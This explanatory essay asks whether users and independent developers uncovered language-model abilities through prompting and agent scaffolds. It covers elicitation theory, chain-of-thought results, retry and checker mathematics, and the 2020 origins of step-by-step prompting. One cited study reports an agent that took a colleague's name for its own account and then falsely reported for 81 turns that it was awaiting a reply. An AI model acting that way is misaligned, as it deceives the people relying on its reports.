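# Community discoveries in prompting and agent scaffolding

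## What prompts, scaffolds and agents are, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that continues text. The strongest models come from a few companies, known in the field as laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2020, many people outside these companies have looked for ways to get better results from a finished model without training it again. Some reword the text they give it. Others write programs that call the model repeatedly, keep notes for it and carry out the commands it writes. A well-known example is AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user.

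People disagree about whether these outsiders brought out capabilities that the laboratories had missed or mostly packaged the models' existing abilities in forms that more people could use. The answer is relevant to whether software able to pursue long, open-ended goals by itself could first appear outside the laboratories. Some of the disagreement goes away once "capability", "missed" and "outside" have fixed meanings.

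### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of the phrase "the cat sat on the", which turns into six integers beginning with 3086 and 9059, and which the model will almost certainly continue with "mat". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the starting text and the answer y consists of the tokens y1, y2, ..., yn, then the probability of the whole answer is

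p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × ... × p(yn | x, y1, ..., yn−1).

The prompt is the starting text x. The function p depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning changes p by training the model further on additional data. Prompting changes only x, but this can still affect the output a great deal, because different openings have different likely continuations. For instance, a prompt that asks for working first leads the model to write a chain of thought (intermediate steps before its answer), and the answer then follows from text that includes those steps.

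A chat with a model works the same way. The software formats the conversation as a script, and the model fills in the assistant's next line. Willison explains that models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the software has to resend the entire conversation each time the user adds a message.

Users rarely write the whole prompt. Most coding products start with a system prompt, instructions that the user does not see and that can run to hundreds of lines. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's server assembles the prompt for Codex, the company's coding tool. A system message whose content the server controls comes first, followed by the tool descriptions, further instructions, and then the conversation. So a person who reports a new prompting trick is reporting on their own words plus text that they may not be able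 to see and that the company can change.

### How a scaffold turns text into actions

In an invented example, a shop's program adds up prices, and one of its tests fails. A programmer asks for a fix. The scaffold, an ordinary program, combines its standing instructions and this request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a line of text that is a command to run the tests. Nothing happens on the computer until the scaffold finds the command and runs it. The test result shows that the total for three items at 2 pounds each was 4 pounds instead of 6. The scaffold adds the command and the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

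The prompt now contains a new fact, so the most likely continuation is different. The model writes a command to display the file. The scaffold runs it, and the file shows a loop that starts counting at 1. Python counts from 0, so the loop skips the first price. The model writes a command that changes the 1 to a 0, and then one that runs the tests again. The tests pass. The model then writes a closing message with no command, and the scaffold stops.

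Engineers call this tool use, where a tool is any function that the scaffold offers to the model and runs on request. It takes very little code. Willison says a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines, though a good one takes much more work. The core of *mini-swe-agent*, a coding agent from a group at Princeton and Stanford, is about 100 lines of Python, according to its project page. Its only tool is the command line, and it appends each step to the message history. A reader in the Hacker News discussion of ghuntley's *How to build a coding agent* posted the instructions from an early version of *mini-swe-agent*, which were to reply with a single shell command and to print a set phrase when the task was finished.

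The prompt in such a loop keeps growing, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which could fill the window. Codex therefore "compacts" the conversation past a certain length by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items that represents it. After that, the model appears to remember only what the compaction kept of the earlier conversation.

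"Scaffold" and "harness" mean the same thing. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses both for everything in an agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the system prompt and the code that routes tool calls and extracts the final answer. An agent is the model and scaffold together, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing towards a goal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair of model and harness, ⟨M, H⟩, and divides the harness into six jobs. In the shop example, these are observation (showing the model the test output), context (deciding what stays in the prompt), control (running the loop), action (executing commands), state (keeping the edited files) and verification (running the tests).

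Writers use "agent" and "harness" inconsistently. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka says that strictly the agent is the decision-making loop and the harness is the software around it, but then uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" more or less interchangeably. So when someone writes that "the agent" improved, the improvement may be in the model, the scaffold, or how well the two fit together.

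### Eliciting, packaging and adding

When a new method makes a model succeed at a task it used to fail, the method may have elicited an ability, packaged one, or added something the model lacked.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompt, scaffold or light further training. It is hard to say which abilities a model "already has", because it gives some tiny probability to a vast number of token sequences and so, in a strict sense, "can" produce almost any answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, address this with "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Their paper is about training methods and applies to prompts only by analogy, but it suggests a usable test, which is to let the model try many times without the new method.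 A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and a 95% chance in 300. Such an ability was already present but rare, and a prompt that makes it common has elicited it.

Success on this test is better evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. Some results require long runs of individually unlikely steps, which Li and Liu call barriers, and repeated sampling may never produce them. A model that fails 1,000 times might still succeed with a method that preserves good partial work. Li and Liu also concede that accessible support has no unique measure and depends on the model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the compute budget. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an ability was "there", because they assume different budgets.

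Showing that an elicited ability had not been seen before requires comparing the new method with the best one known at the time, on the same version of the model, rather than with a careless prompt. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different kinds of prompting, steering and fine-tuning expose different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. Any single test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and a score obtained with a careless prompt is easy to beat.

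Packaging means making a known ability easier to use, cheaper or more widely available without raising the best performance achieved. The evidence for it is that someone had already got an equally good result from the same model with a clumsier method. Download counts and enthusiastic users are consistent with packaging, so they cannot by themselves establish a stronger claim.

Agents make this category hard to apply. Before there were coding agents, a programmer could paste an error message into a chat window, copy the suggested command into a terminal, and paste the output back. A scaffold that does the copying may produce the same repaired file, and judged only by that file, the scaffold is packaging. But the programmer also decided which errors to paste, which suggestions to ignore and when to stop. A system that works without the programmer's decisions does something the model in the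 chat window did not do. Anyone making a claim about agency therefore has to count the human's help as part of the old method and state how much of it the new method still needs.

Adding is the clearest of the three in principle. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), illustrates scaffolding with a calculator app that improves a model's performance in mathematics. A store of notes from last week's session and a program that checks answers are also additions. Guo and colleagues draw the same line for prompts, saying that wording can clarify a task and elicit latent abilities, but prompting alone cannot supply missing knowledge. If the user types the missing fact into the prompt, the user has supplied it. To show that the calculator added an ability, researchers need to remove it, keep the model, the instructions and the number of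 attempts the same, and see whether performance falls. If it does, the ability belongs to the combined system and was not latent in the model.

Checkers are hard to classify. A checker that only picks the one correct answer out of 100 finished ones brings out a rare success that the model produced unaided, which is closer to elicitation on Li and Liu's account. But the failed test in the shop example gave the model information it could not have inferred from the request, namely that the total came to 4.

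A released model's capability overhang is the gap between what it can do with the best known methods and what people have so far seen it do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term differently, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Better packaging alone could close that second gap, but closing the first requires discovering abilities nobody has seen yet. Nobody knows how large the overhang in unseen abilities is now. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses, without measurements, that it has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because the laboratories' own reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) has brought out many of the abilities that were easy to reach, though some overhang may remain in messy tasks with no clear measure of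 success.

### What it means for a laboratory to have missed something

The claim that the laboratories missed a discovery can mean that they did not know about it, that they knew but had not published it, or that they had published it but not built a product from it. Each meaning requires different evidence and implies a very different amount of credit for the outsiders.

The claim that a company didn't know what its model could do is the most interesting and the hardest to prove, since the company's silence could equally mean secrecy. Proving it takes a statement from inside the company, preferably made at the time. Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. According to the report, OpenAI had itself found some unexpected abilities in GPT-3 during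 training, such as speaking Italian, but learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, although it is one executive's recollection at second hand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader claim in a March 2023 passage reproduced by Willison (2023). He wrote that GPT-4 had a capability overhang and that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue" about the full extent of its abilities at release. This is weaker evidence, because Clark was by then at a rival company and the passage names no particular ability that OpenAI had overlooked.

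When a laboratory keeps a discovery private, the useful evidence is internal, such as dated documents, old demonstrations and staff testimony. In *The Uneven AI Frontier*, Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalls using GPT-4 to understand video by sampling frames and captioning them intelligently. Another company later announced the same ability to much attention, and Mayne describes OpenAI's silence as a missed opportunity. Mayne has a stake in the credit, and says the work was not a complete secret. Still, the account shows why the date of a first public demonstration cannot settle who found something first. An outsider who publishes something a laboratory kept private tells the public something new, and may well have found it independently, but the laboratory did not overlook it.

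Publication without a product is the easiest case to check. The evidence needed is a dated paper or manual from the laboratory that describes the same method, not just a similar one, and the absence of any product using that method when the outsiders released theirs. In that case, the laboratory missed a use or a market.

The strong claim for the outsiders therefore requires both that they elicited or added something and that the laboratory did not know of it. A popular tool built on a published method is not evidence of either.

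### Who counts as the community

The community here means users, independent developers and academics who do not work for the company that trained the model. It does not include researchers at one laboratory who experiment on another laboratory's model, because they have a laboratory's money and colleagues.

Academics fit the definition but are not typical hobbyists. The makers of *mini-swe-agent* work at two of the richest universities in the world, and they list Meta and NVIDIA among its users. Their work is good evidence that a method can originate outside the company that trained the model, but poor evidence of what one person can do with a laptop and a free weekend. Start-ups are even less like hobbyists. Guo and colleagues list the coding agent Devin and the general-purpose agent Manus among prominent systems, and both came from companies whose paid engineers built on existing models.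 It is fairest to treat such firms as a separate group, neither laboratories nor hobbyists. Some hobbyists later take jobs at laboratories. Methods they published before being hired count as community methods, and what they build afterwards counts as the laboratory's.

### AGI-level agency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a hypothetical "model or system" that does at least as well as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The words "or system" allow for a model that reaches this level only with a scaffold around it. AGI-level agency is narrower. It means pursuing open-ended goals across many fields for weeks, at a skilled person's level, without needing a human to rescue it. An agent that repairs the shop's program in five steps falls far short of this, as does one that works for a month but needs somebody to restart it every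 afternoon.

If a scaffold on a widely available model were enough for AGI-level agency, anyone with access to that model and a moderate budget could build it, and many actors probably would. If AGI-level agency requires new training at the largest scale, it can begin only in the few organisations able to pay for that training, and governments already know to watch them.

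## What theory says a prompt or a loop can add to a fixed model

A prompt or a loop doesn't change a model's weights, but theorists have described four ways it could still improve results. A prompt can steer the model to a task it learned in training. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation. A scaffold can supply memory and tools. It can also check results and ask the model again when they are wrong.

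### Steering the model to a task it already knows

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, tested few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the real question. GPT-3 generally did better with more examples, which looked like learning from the prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples mostly indicate which of its many learned tasks the model should perform, which they called task location. A few French sentences with translations cannot teach a model French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights. In a small translation experiment, Reynolds and McDonell found prompts without examples that did at least as well as few-shot prompts.

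If we assume that a model never gets the right answer while doing the wrong task, the idea fits in one line:

P(correct) = P(right task) × P(correct, given the right task).

Suppose an ambiguous prompt makes a model translate a French sentence only 60% of the time and otherwise continue the text in French. If 90% of its translations are correct, it scores 54%. Better wording can make it translate every time, which raises the score to 90% but no higher. The gain from rewording is therefore larger when the original prompt is worse. Reynolds and McDonell saw this kind of failure with OpenAI's example-free prompt, which often led GPT-3 to write another French sentence or a row of underscores instead of attempting a translation.

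*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer (the type of network behind language models) of finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. But that transformer is built for the purpose, and users have to work with the model they are given. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a fixed transformer with a single layer, one can construct two input-output pairs such that no single prompt of any length makes the model produce both outputs.

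*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example. If a model is trained to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, no prompt can turn it into an ideal predictor for a coin that has one of two known biases. Example flips can only concentrate its estimate of the bias around a single value. Even "soft" prompts, which consist of tuned numbers instead of words and allow more freedom than typing in a chat window, did not overcome this limit.

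### Giving the model more steps of computation

A transformer runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the first token has to be the answer, the model gets one pass through those layers however hard the question is. Reynolds and McDonell compared this to making a person take a test without scratch paper.

Picture five different cups in a row and a list of n swaps. A model that writes down the new order after every swap has only one swap to work out at a time. A model that must answer at once has to combine all n swaps within its fixed stack of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add as the input length n grows:

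- With no written steps, transformers can solve only problems that fit into circuits of constant depth, a class called TC0. Earlier work had established this. It rules out the cups for lists of every length, and also finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
- With a number of steps proportional to log n, little changes. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help.
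- With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, which is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are such a machine, with 120 possible orders.
- With a polynomial number of steps (n², n³ and so on), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

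The negative results rest on conjectures, such as the one that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems that includes the cups. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, listed as open whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed an idealised transformer by hand. Its attention spreads equally over the positions it selects, it normalises chosen parts of its internal state, and the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They showed that it can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in t written steps. Both the negative and positive results describe what happens as n grows without limit, so a transformer may still be able to handle a short list of swaps in one pass. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*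 (2026) proves that, in this idealised setting, even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the set of problems that transformers can solve.

Measurements on real models roughly fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps helped three models on mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. The paper explains this by assigning the benchmarks to complexity classes. That is a stretch, because complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with the length of the input, and an exam question has a fixed length. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the steps supply computation but no facts.

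Whether this counts as elicitation depends on the comparison. Asking a model to show its working elicits a kind of text that it could have written unasked. But writing out the steps lets the model do computation that doesn't fit in a one-token answer, and a thousand separate one-token answers can't replace one long calculation.

### Supplying memory and tools

A model reads a bounded amount of text in each call, so it cannot run every program on every input unless something carries information between calls. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory without retraining it. The memory is a set of named slots. In each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from one slot, fills in values from other slots and calls the model. It then searches the reply for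 new values to store, including the next prompt.

Schuurmans of Google Brain used this arrangement to simulate a known Turing machine that has 15 states and two symbols and can run any program. The proof only required checking that the model replied correctly in each of the 29 situations that could arise, and it did. With enough memory, then, this model can compute anything a computer can.

This shows little about practice, because in each cycle the model only picks one of two prewritten lines, depending on whether a symbol is 0 or 1. A person has to put the algorithm in the prompts and the memory. To make this system repair a faulty program, somebody would first have to write a program that repairs programs, in a form that a 15-state machine can run. Some other models failed even at picking the right line, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to if-then-else instructions.

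A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), found that a language model does not need external memory to be computationally universal, though it acknowledges that such extensions have practical benefits. If a model is universal with or without external memory, universality cannot explain why memory helps.

The practical benefits are more ordinary. Notes and test runs supply facts that the prompt would otherwise lack, and a calculator avoids the model's occasional arithmetic mistakes, which matter a lot over a long task.

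### Checking and retrying

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs a failed step. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. Five steps give 59% at p = 0.9 and 95% at p = 0.99. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length at which success drops to one half, which is about ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

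If each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time. Using exact tools for three of the steps raises this to 48%. Having a perfect checker examine each step and allow up to three tries helps much more, even without those tools. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the task succeeds with probability 0.999^10, or 99%. This takes about 11 calls on average instead of 10. If the checker examines only the finished work and allows up to three complete attempts, the success rate is 1 − 0.651³, or 72%, and the task takes about 21 calls on average, because every restart discards the good steps along with the bad ones.

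On a 100-step task, the same model would succeed unaided about once in 38,000 runs, but 90% of the time if it had up to three tries at each step and each try was checked. A test of 1,000 unaided runs would most likely contain no successes and so fail to reveal the ability.

Real checkers make mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Let the checker accept a right result with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that it accepts any given try is s = τp + f(1 − p). With up to N tries, the chance of ending with a right result is

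(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More tries push the second factor towards 1 but do not change the first, the share of accepted results that are right. If the checker passes every right result and half of the wrong ones, the first factor is 0.9/0.95, or 0.947. Ten steps then all succeed at most 58% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

The benefit of retrying also depends on failures being independent. If half of the model's failures come from steps it can never do, a single try still succeeds 90% of the time on average, but three tries with a perfect checker succeed on only 95% of steps.

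| Ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed on one try | Success per step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.900 | 35% |
| Three tries, perfect checker | 0.999 | 99% |
| Three tries, checker passes 20% of wrong results | 0.978 | 80% |
| Three tries, checker passes 50% of wrong results | 0.947 | 58% |
| Three tries, perfect checker, half of failures permanent | 0.950 | 60% |

Both problems are common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If its tries were independent, it would get at least one right answer in ten tries on 96% of problems. The measured figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding judges can fail too. On another set of mathematics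 problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

Bad checks also limit how far retries can make up for a weak model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming problems until their code passed basic tests, then ran more thorough tests on that code. The weaker the model, the more often its passing code was wrong. For several models, even unlimited tries could not match a single answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger model. When the researchers penalized wrong code that passed the basic tests, the best number of tries was often below ten and sometimes zero. Proof checkers avoid this problem because they accept only valid proofs, but most tasks have no equivalent.

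Voting can replace a checker when wrong answers seldom coincide. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model proposed one move, and the scaffold accepted a move when it was three votes ahead of every other. If a move needs a lead of k votes and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single call is right. For the ten steps at p = 0.9, a three-vote lead gives a 99% chance of getting all ten right without a checker.

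The system made every move correctly. It needed p above one half and nearly independent errors, and the scaffold discarded overlong or badly formatted replies partly to keep errors independent. One step still took 18 rounds of votes. The researchers, from Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, also split the task into single moves in advance and put the winning strategy in every prompt. Their result therefore shows how reliable a scaffold can make a small model at carrying out a plan, but not whether a loop helps it find one.

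### Why an unchecked loop makes errors worse

The p^n model stops at the first failed step, but a running agent continues with that step in its next prompt. Suppose the model in the shop example misreads the test output and writes that the price list is wrong. The scaffold adds that sentence to the prompt without marking it as a mistake, and a likely continuation is a command that edits the price list. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how later steps reuse an early wrong table or diagnosis as if it were correct, so the final output can be consistent but wrong.

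Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary of words with number values and asking for a running total, one word per turn, so that the task needed neither planning nor outside knowledge. They then altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected. Further training can therefore largely remove a weakness that scaffold builders would otherwise have to work around.

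An agent often has evidence of its mistake available to read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, later evidence contradicted it before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes.

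Agents can also do better than p^n. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of dependent requests to software services, found that GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. If failures were independent, it would pass 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since the long version does not check every intermediate result. The rest comes from correlation, because a model that handles the early segments of a task tends to handle the later ones too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, for reasons that nobody can yet predict.

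### Which mechanisms add an ability, and why theory cannot size the gain

A prompt that helps a fixed model locate a task reveals an ability the model already has. When a prompt gets the model to write out its steps, the prompt reveals a habit and the extra text adds computation. Memory and tools add to what the model can do. Checking by a vote among the model's own answers reveals what it already tends to get right, while checking with a test adds outside information when the test fails.

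The theorems do not settle how much a given model gains from a prompt or a loop. They concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights, and training may never find those weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with the single-pass answers of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that it would be easy, and no theory accounted for all the results. Even a correct prediction could have the wrong explanation. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones), but the trained networks failed to fit even their training examples, which points to a problem with learning.

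The retry formulas are exact, but someone has to measure their inputs. In the table above, the same model with the same three tries scores between 58% and 99%, depending on the checker and on how failures cluster. Iyengar's method starts from a trial in which each task typically gets 8 to 64 attempts with known outcomes. A laboratory can't calculate these numbers from the model's weights either. It has to try prompts and scaffolds like everyone else, so an outsider could find a good one first.

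## Who first got language models to reason step by step

Language models answer many hard questions better if they write out their working first. Google researchers named this method "chain of thought prompting" in January 2022. By then, players of a text adventure game had been doing something very similar for about a year and a half, and researchers had been training models on written solutions for even longer. Who gets the credit depends on whether the discovery was training models on written solutions, prompting them to write out their working, or naming the method.

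### What GPT-3 users found in July 2020

In mid-2020 OpenAI gave a limited number of developers access to GPT-3 through an API, which let their programs send text to the model. Other people used GPT-3 through the "Dragon" setting of AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model writes the story and the player types what happens next.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen has kept a long-running account of what these people did. According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), they found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, when asked outright. OpenAI's paper on the model had reported the same weakness. But players could get right answers from GPT-3 by setting up a fictional conversation with a character and having the character work through the problem.

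Suppose a player asks the model for 17 × 24. The model has to produce the answer at once and guesses wrong. If the player instead has a clever character in the story explain the calculation to a friend, the character says that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Gwern speculates that models don't write out the steps by default because people rarely do so in the text that models learn from. A scene in which someone explains a calculation makes the steps a likely continuation.

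Some traces of the original posts survive in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, which lists screenshots from the video games board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. In one, players talk to a character called Holo the Wise Wolf, and in another the arithmetic takes place in a scenario based on the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory dates these only to 2020, but it dates two Twitter posts by a user called kleptid to 17 July 2020. This is evidently the KaryoKleptid whom Reynolds and McDonell credit with experiments in AI Dungeon, one of which taught GPT-3 to check possible answers one after another. The directory also lists a 2020 post by a user named blixt, who found it helpful to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. Several people were evidently trying this at around the same time, and the dates don't show who was first.

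Reynolds and McDonell also credit Zachary Robertson, who was unusually open in a 2020 post about what went wrong. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to sum a list of numbers recursively, by adding the first number to the sum of the rest. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered after a hint. Robertson then used two separate sessions, one to return the first item of the list and one to keep the running total. The model managed simple additions but struggled with large ones, and twice during the full run Robertson had to discard a reply that wasn't an answer and ask for another. A reader who asked AI Dungeon the opening question got a muddled reply ending with the name of a made-up function.

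### From guided dialogues to fixed prompts

In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell described this work in a paper. They wrote that successful prompting techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media, among users of the API and AI Dungeon, and that there were too many contributions to list.

In the demonstrations by Robertson and KaryoKleptid, a person had guided GPT-3 through each problem. Reynolds and McDonell saw that nobody could do that for thousands of test questions. They proposed that many tasks need neither a human guide nor a specially written prompt, because GPT-3 can already follow many procedures for working through problems. A general opening such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" might be enough.

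When a model writes out its reasoning freely, a program has trouble finding the answer in the text. They had the program calculate, after each new token, how likely the model was to continue with a phrase like "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase, and the model had to give its answer. They suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on a large multiple-choice test, scoring barely above random guessing in some subjects, partly because the format treated its first token as its answer.

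Reynolds and McDonell printed their step-by-step prompts as examples but did not score any of them, and in one example GPT-3's answer is wrong. They told GPT-3 that f(x) = x*x, asked for f(f(3)), and added the sentence about splitting the problem into steps. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9 but then concluded that f(f(3)) is 27 instead of 81.

Reynolds and McDonell took their measurements in a translation experiment, which tested how a prompt indicates the task and did not involve written steps. They used BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. For the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (weights), OpenAI had published a score of 22.4 for French-to-English translation with no examples in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell got 33.3, also with no examples, by labelling one line "French:" and the next "English:". Their reproduction of OpenAI's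 format with ten examples scored 27.9.

Better labels therefore raised the score more than ten solved examples did, though the comparison may overstate their advantage. The reproduction scored lower than OpenAI's published figures where both exist, at 18.7 against 22.4 with no examples and 24.1 against 31.4 with one, so its ten-example score of 27.9 may also be too low. The experiment showed that OpenAI's test without examples had badly underestimated GPT-3, but the new prompt did not reach OpenAI's published score of 38.3 with 64 examples.

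### Written steps in the laboratories

Researchers were training models on written reasoning before GPT-3 existed. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to solve algebra word problems by writing out its reasoning. In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained GPT-3 on the solutions and trained a checker to choose among its attempts. OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

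In late 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, in work from Google, had models write intermediate computations on what they called a scratchpad. This let models add numbers of up to ten digits, evaluate polynomials and work out what Python programs would do. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that the team tried this with a few examples in the prompt as well as with fine-tuning.

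In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the controlled test that the 2020 users had not. They prompted a 137-billion-parameter Google model with eight example problems, giving only the answers in the standard version and adding a few sentences of working before each answer in the other. The working raised the score from 6.3% to 14.8% on GSM8K and from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems.

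Wei and colleagues also tested three explanations for the gain. The model scored 5.7% on GSM8K when it wrote only an equation before its answer, and 5.9% when it wrote the working after the answer. It scored 6.0% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it extra tokens with no content. None of these beat the standard prompt, so the steps had to have content and come before the answer. They also read 50 solutions with right answers and found that all but one had used sound reasoning.

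Later versions of the paper added more models. The GPT-3 in the table is an updated release from OpenAI, not the one people used in 2020.

| Model and number of parameters | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with steps | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google), 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
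| GPT-3 (OpenAI), 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| PaLM (Google), 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

With eight examples and no extra training, PaLM slightly beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached by training on GSM8K. Small models did worse when they wrote out steps, because their steps were fluent but made no sense. This helps explain why nobody discovered step-by-step reasoning with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It also means that the players could make their discovery only because OpenAI had built a model as large as GPT-3 and let outsiders use it.

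Results still depended heavily on who wrote the examples. In one task the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after several people either flipped it or left it alone. With one co-author's examples the model scored 99.6%, and with another's 71.4%, against about 50% with the standard prompt. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Working alone, the first two might reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability. This is a good reason to expect a large crowd of users to find things that a small team misses.

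In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the worked examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer and used the same template for every task. This worked significantly better than asking for the answer directly on arithmetic problems, symbolic puzzles such as the coin task, and logic problems about dates and shuffled objects. Reynolds and McDonell had printed a similar sentence 15 months earlier, but now there were benchmark results to support it. The team came from the University of Tokyo and Google Research, so the paper was neither community work nor purely the work of a laboratory.

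### Was Google beaten to it?

In an April 2026 *Atlantic* article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, Alex Reisner argued that gamers on 4chan invented step-by-step reasoning in 2020 and that the AI industry is just copying it. These are two separate claims, one about who was first and one about where the laboratories got the idea.

The dates support different people for different achievements.

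| Achievement | Earliest dated example above | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to write its reasoning | Ling and colleagues | 2017 |
| Getting a general model to work in steps by prompting alone | GPT-3 users on 4chan and Twitter | July 2020 |
| Publishing general prompts for steps, with no human guide | Reynolds and McDonell | February 2021 |
| Measuring the gain from worked examples across many kinds of reasoning | Wei and colleagues | January 2022 |
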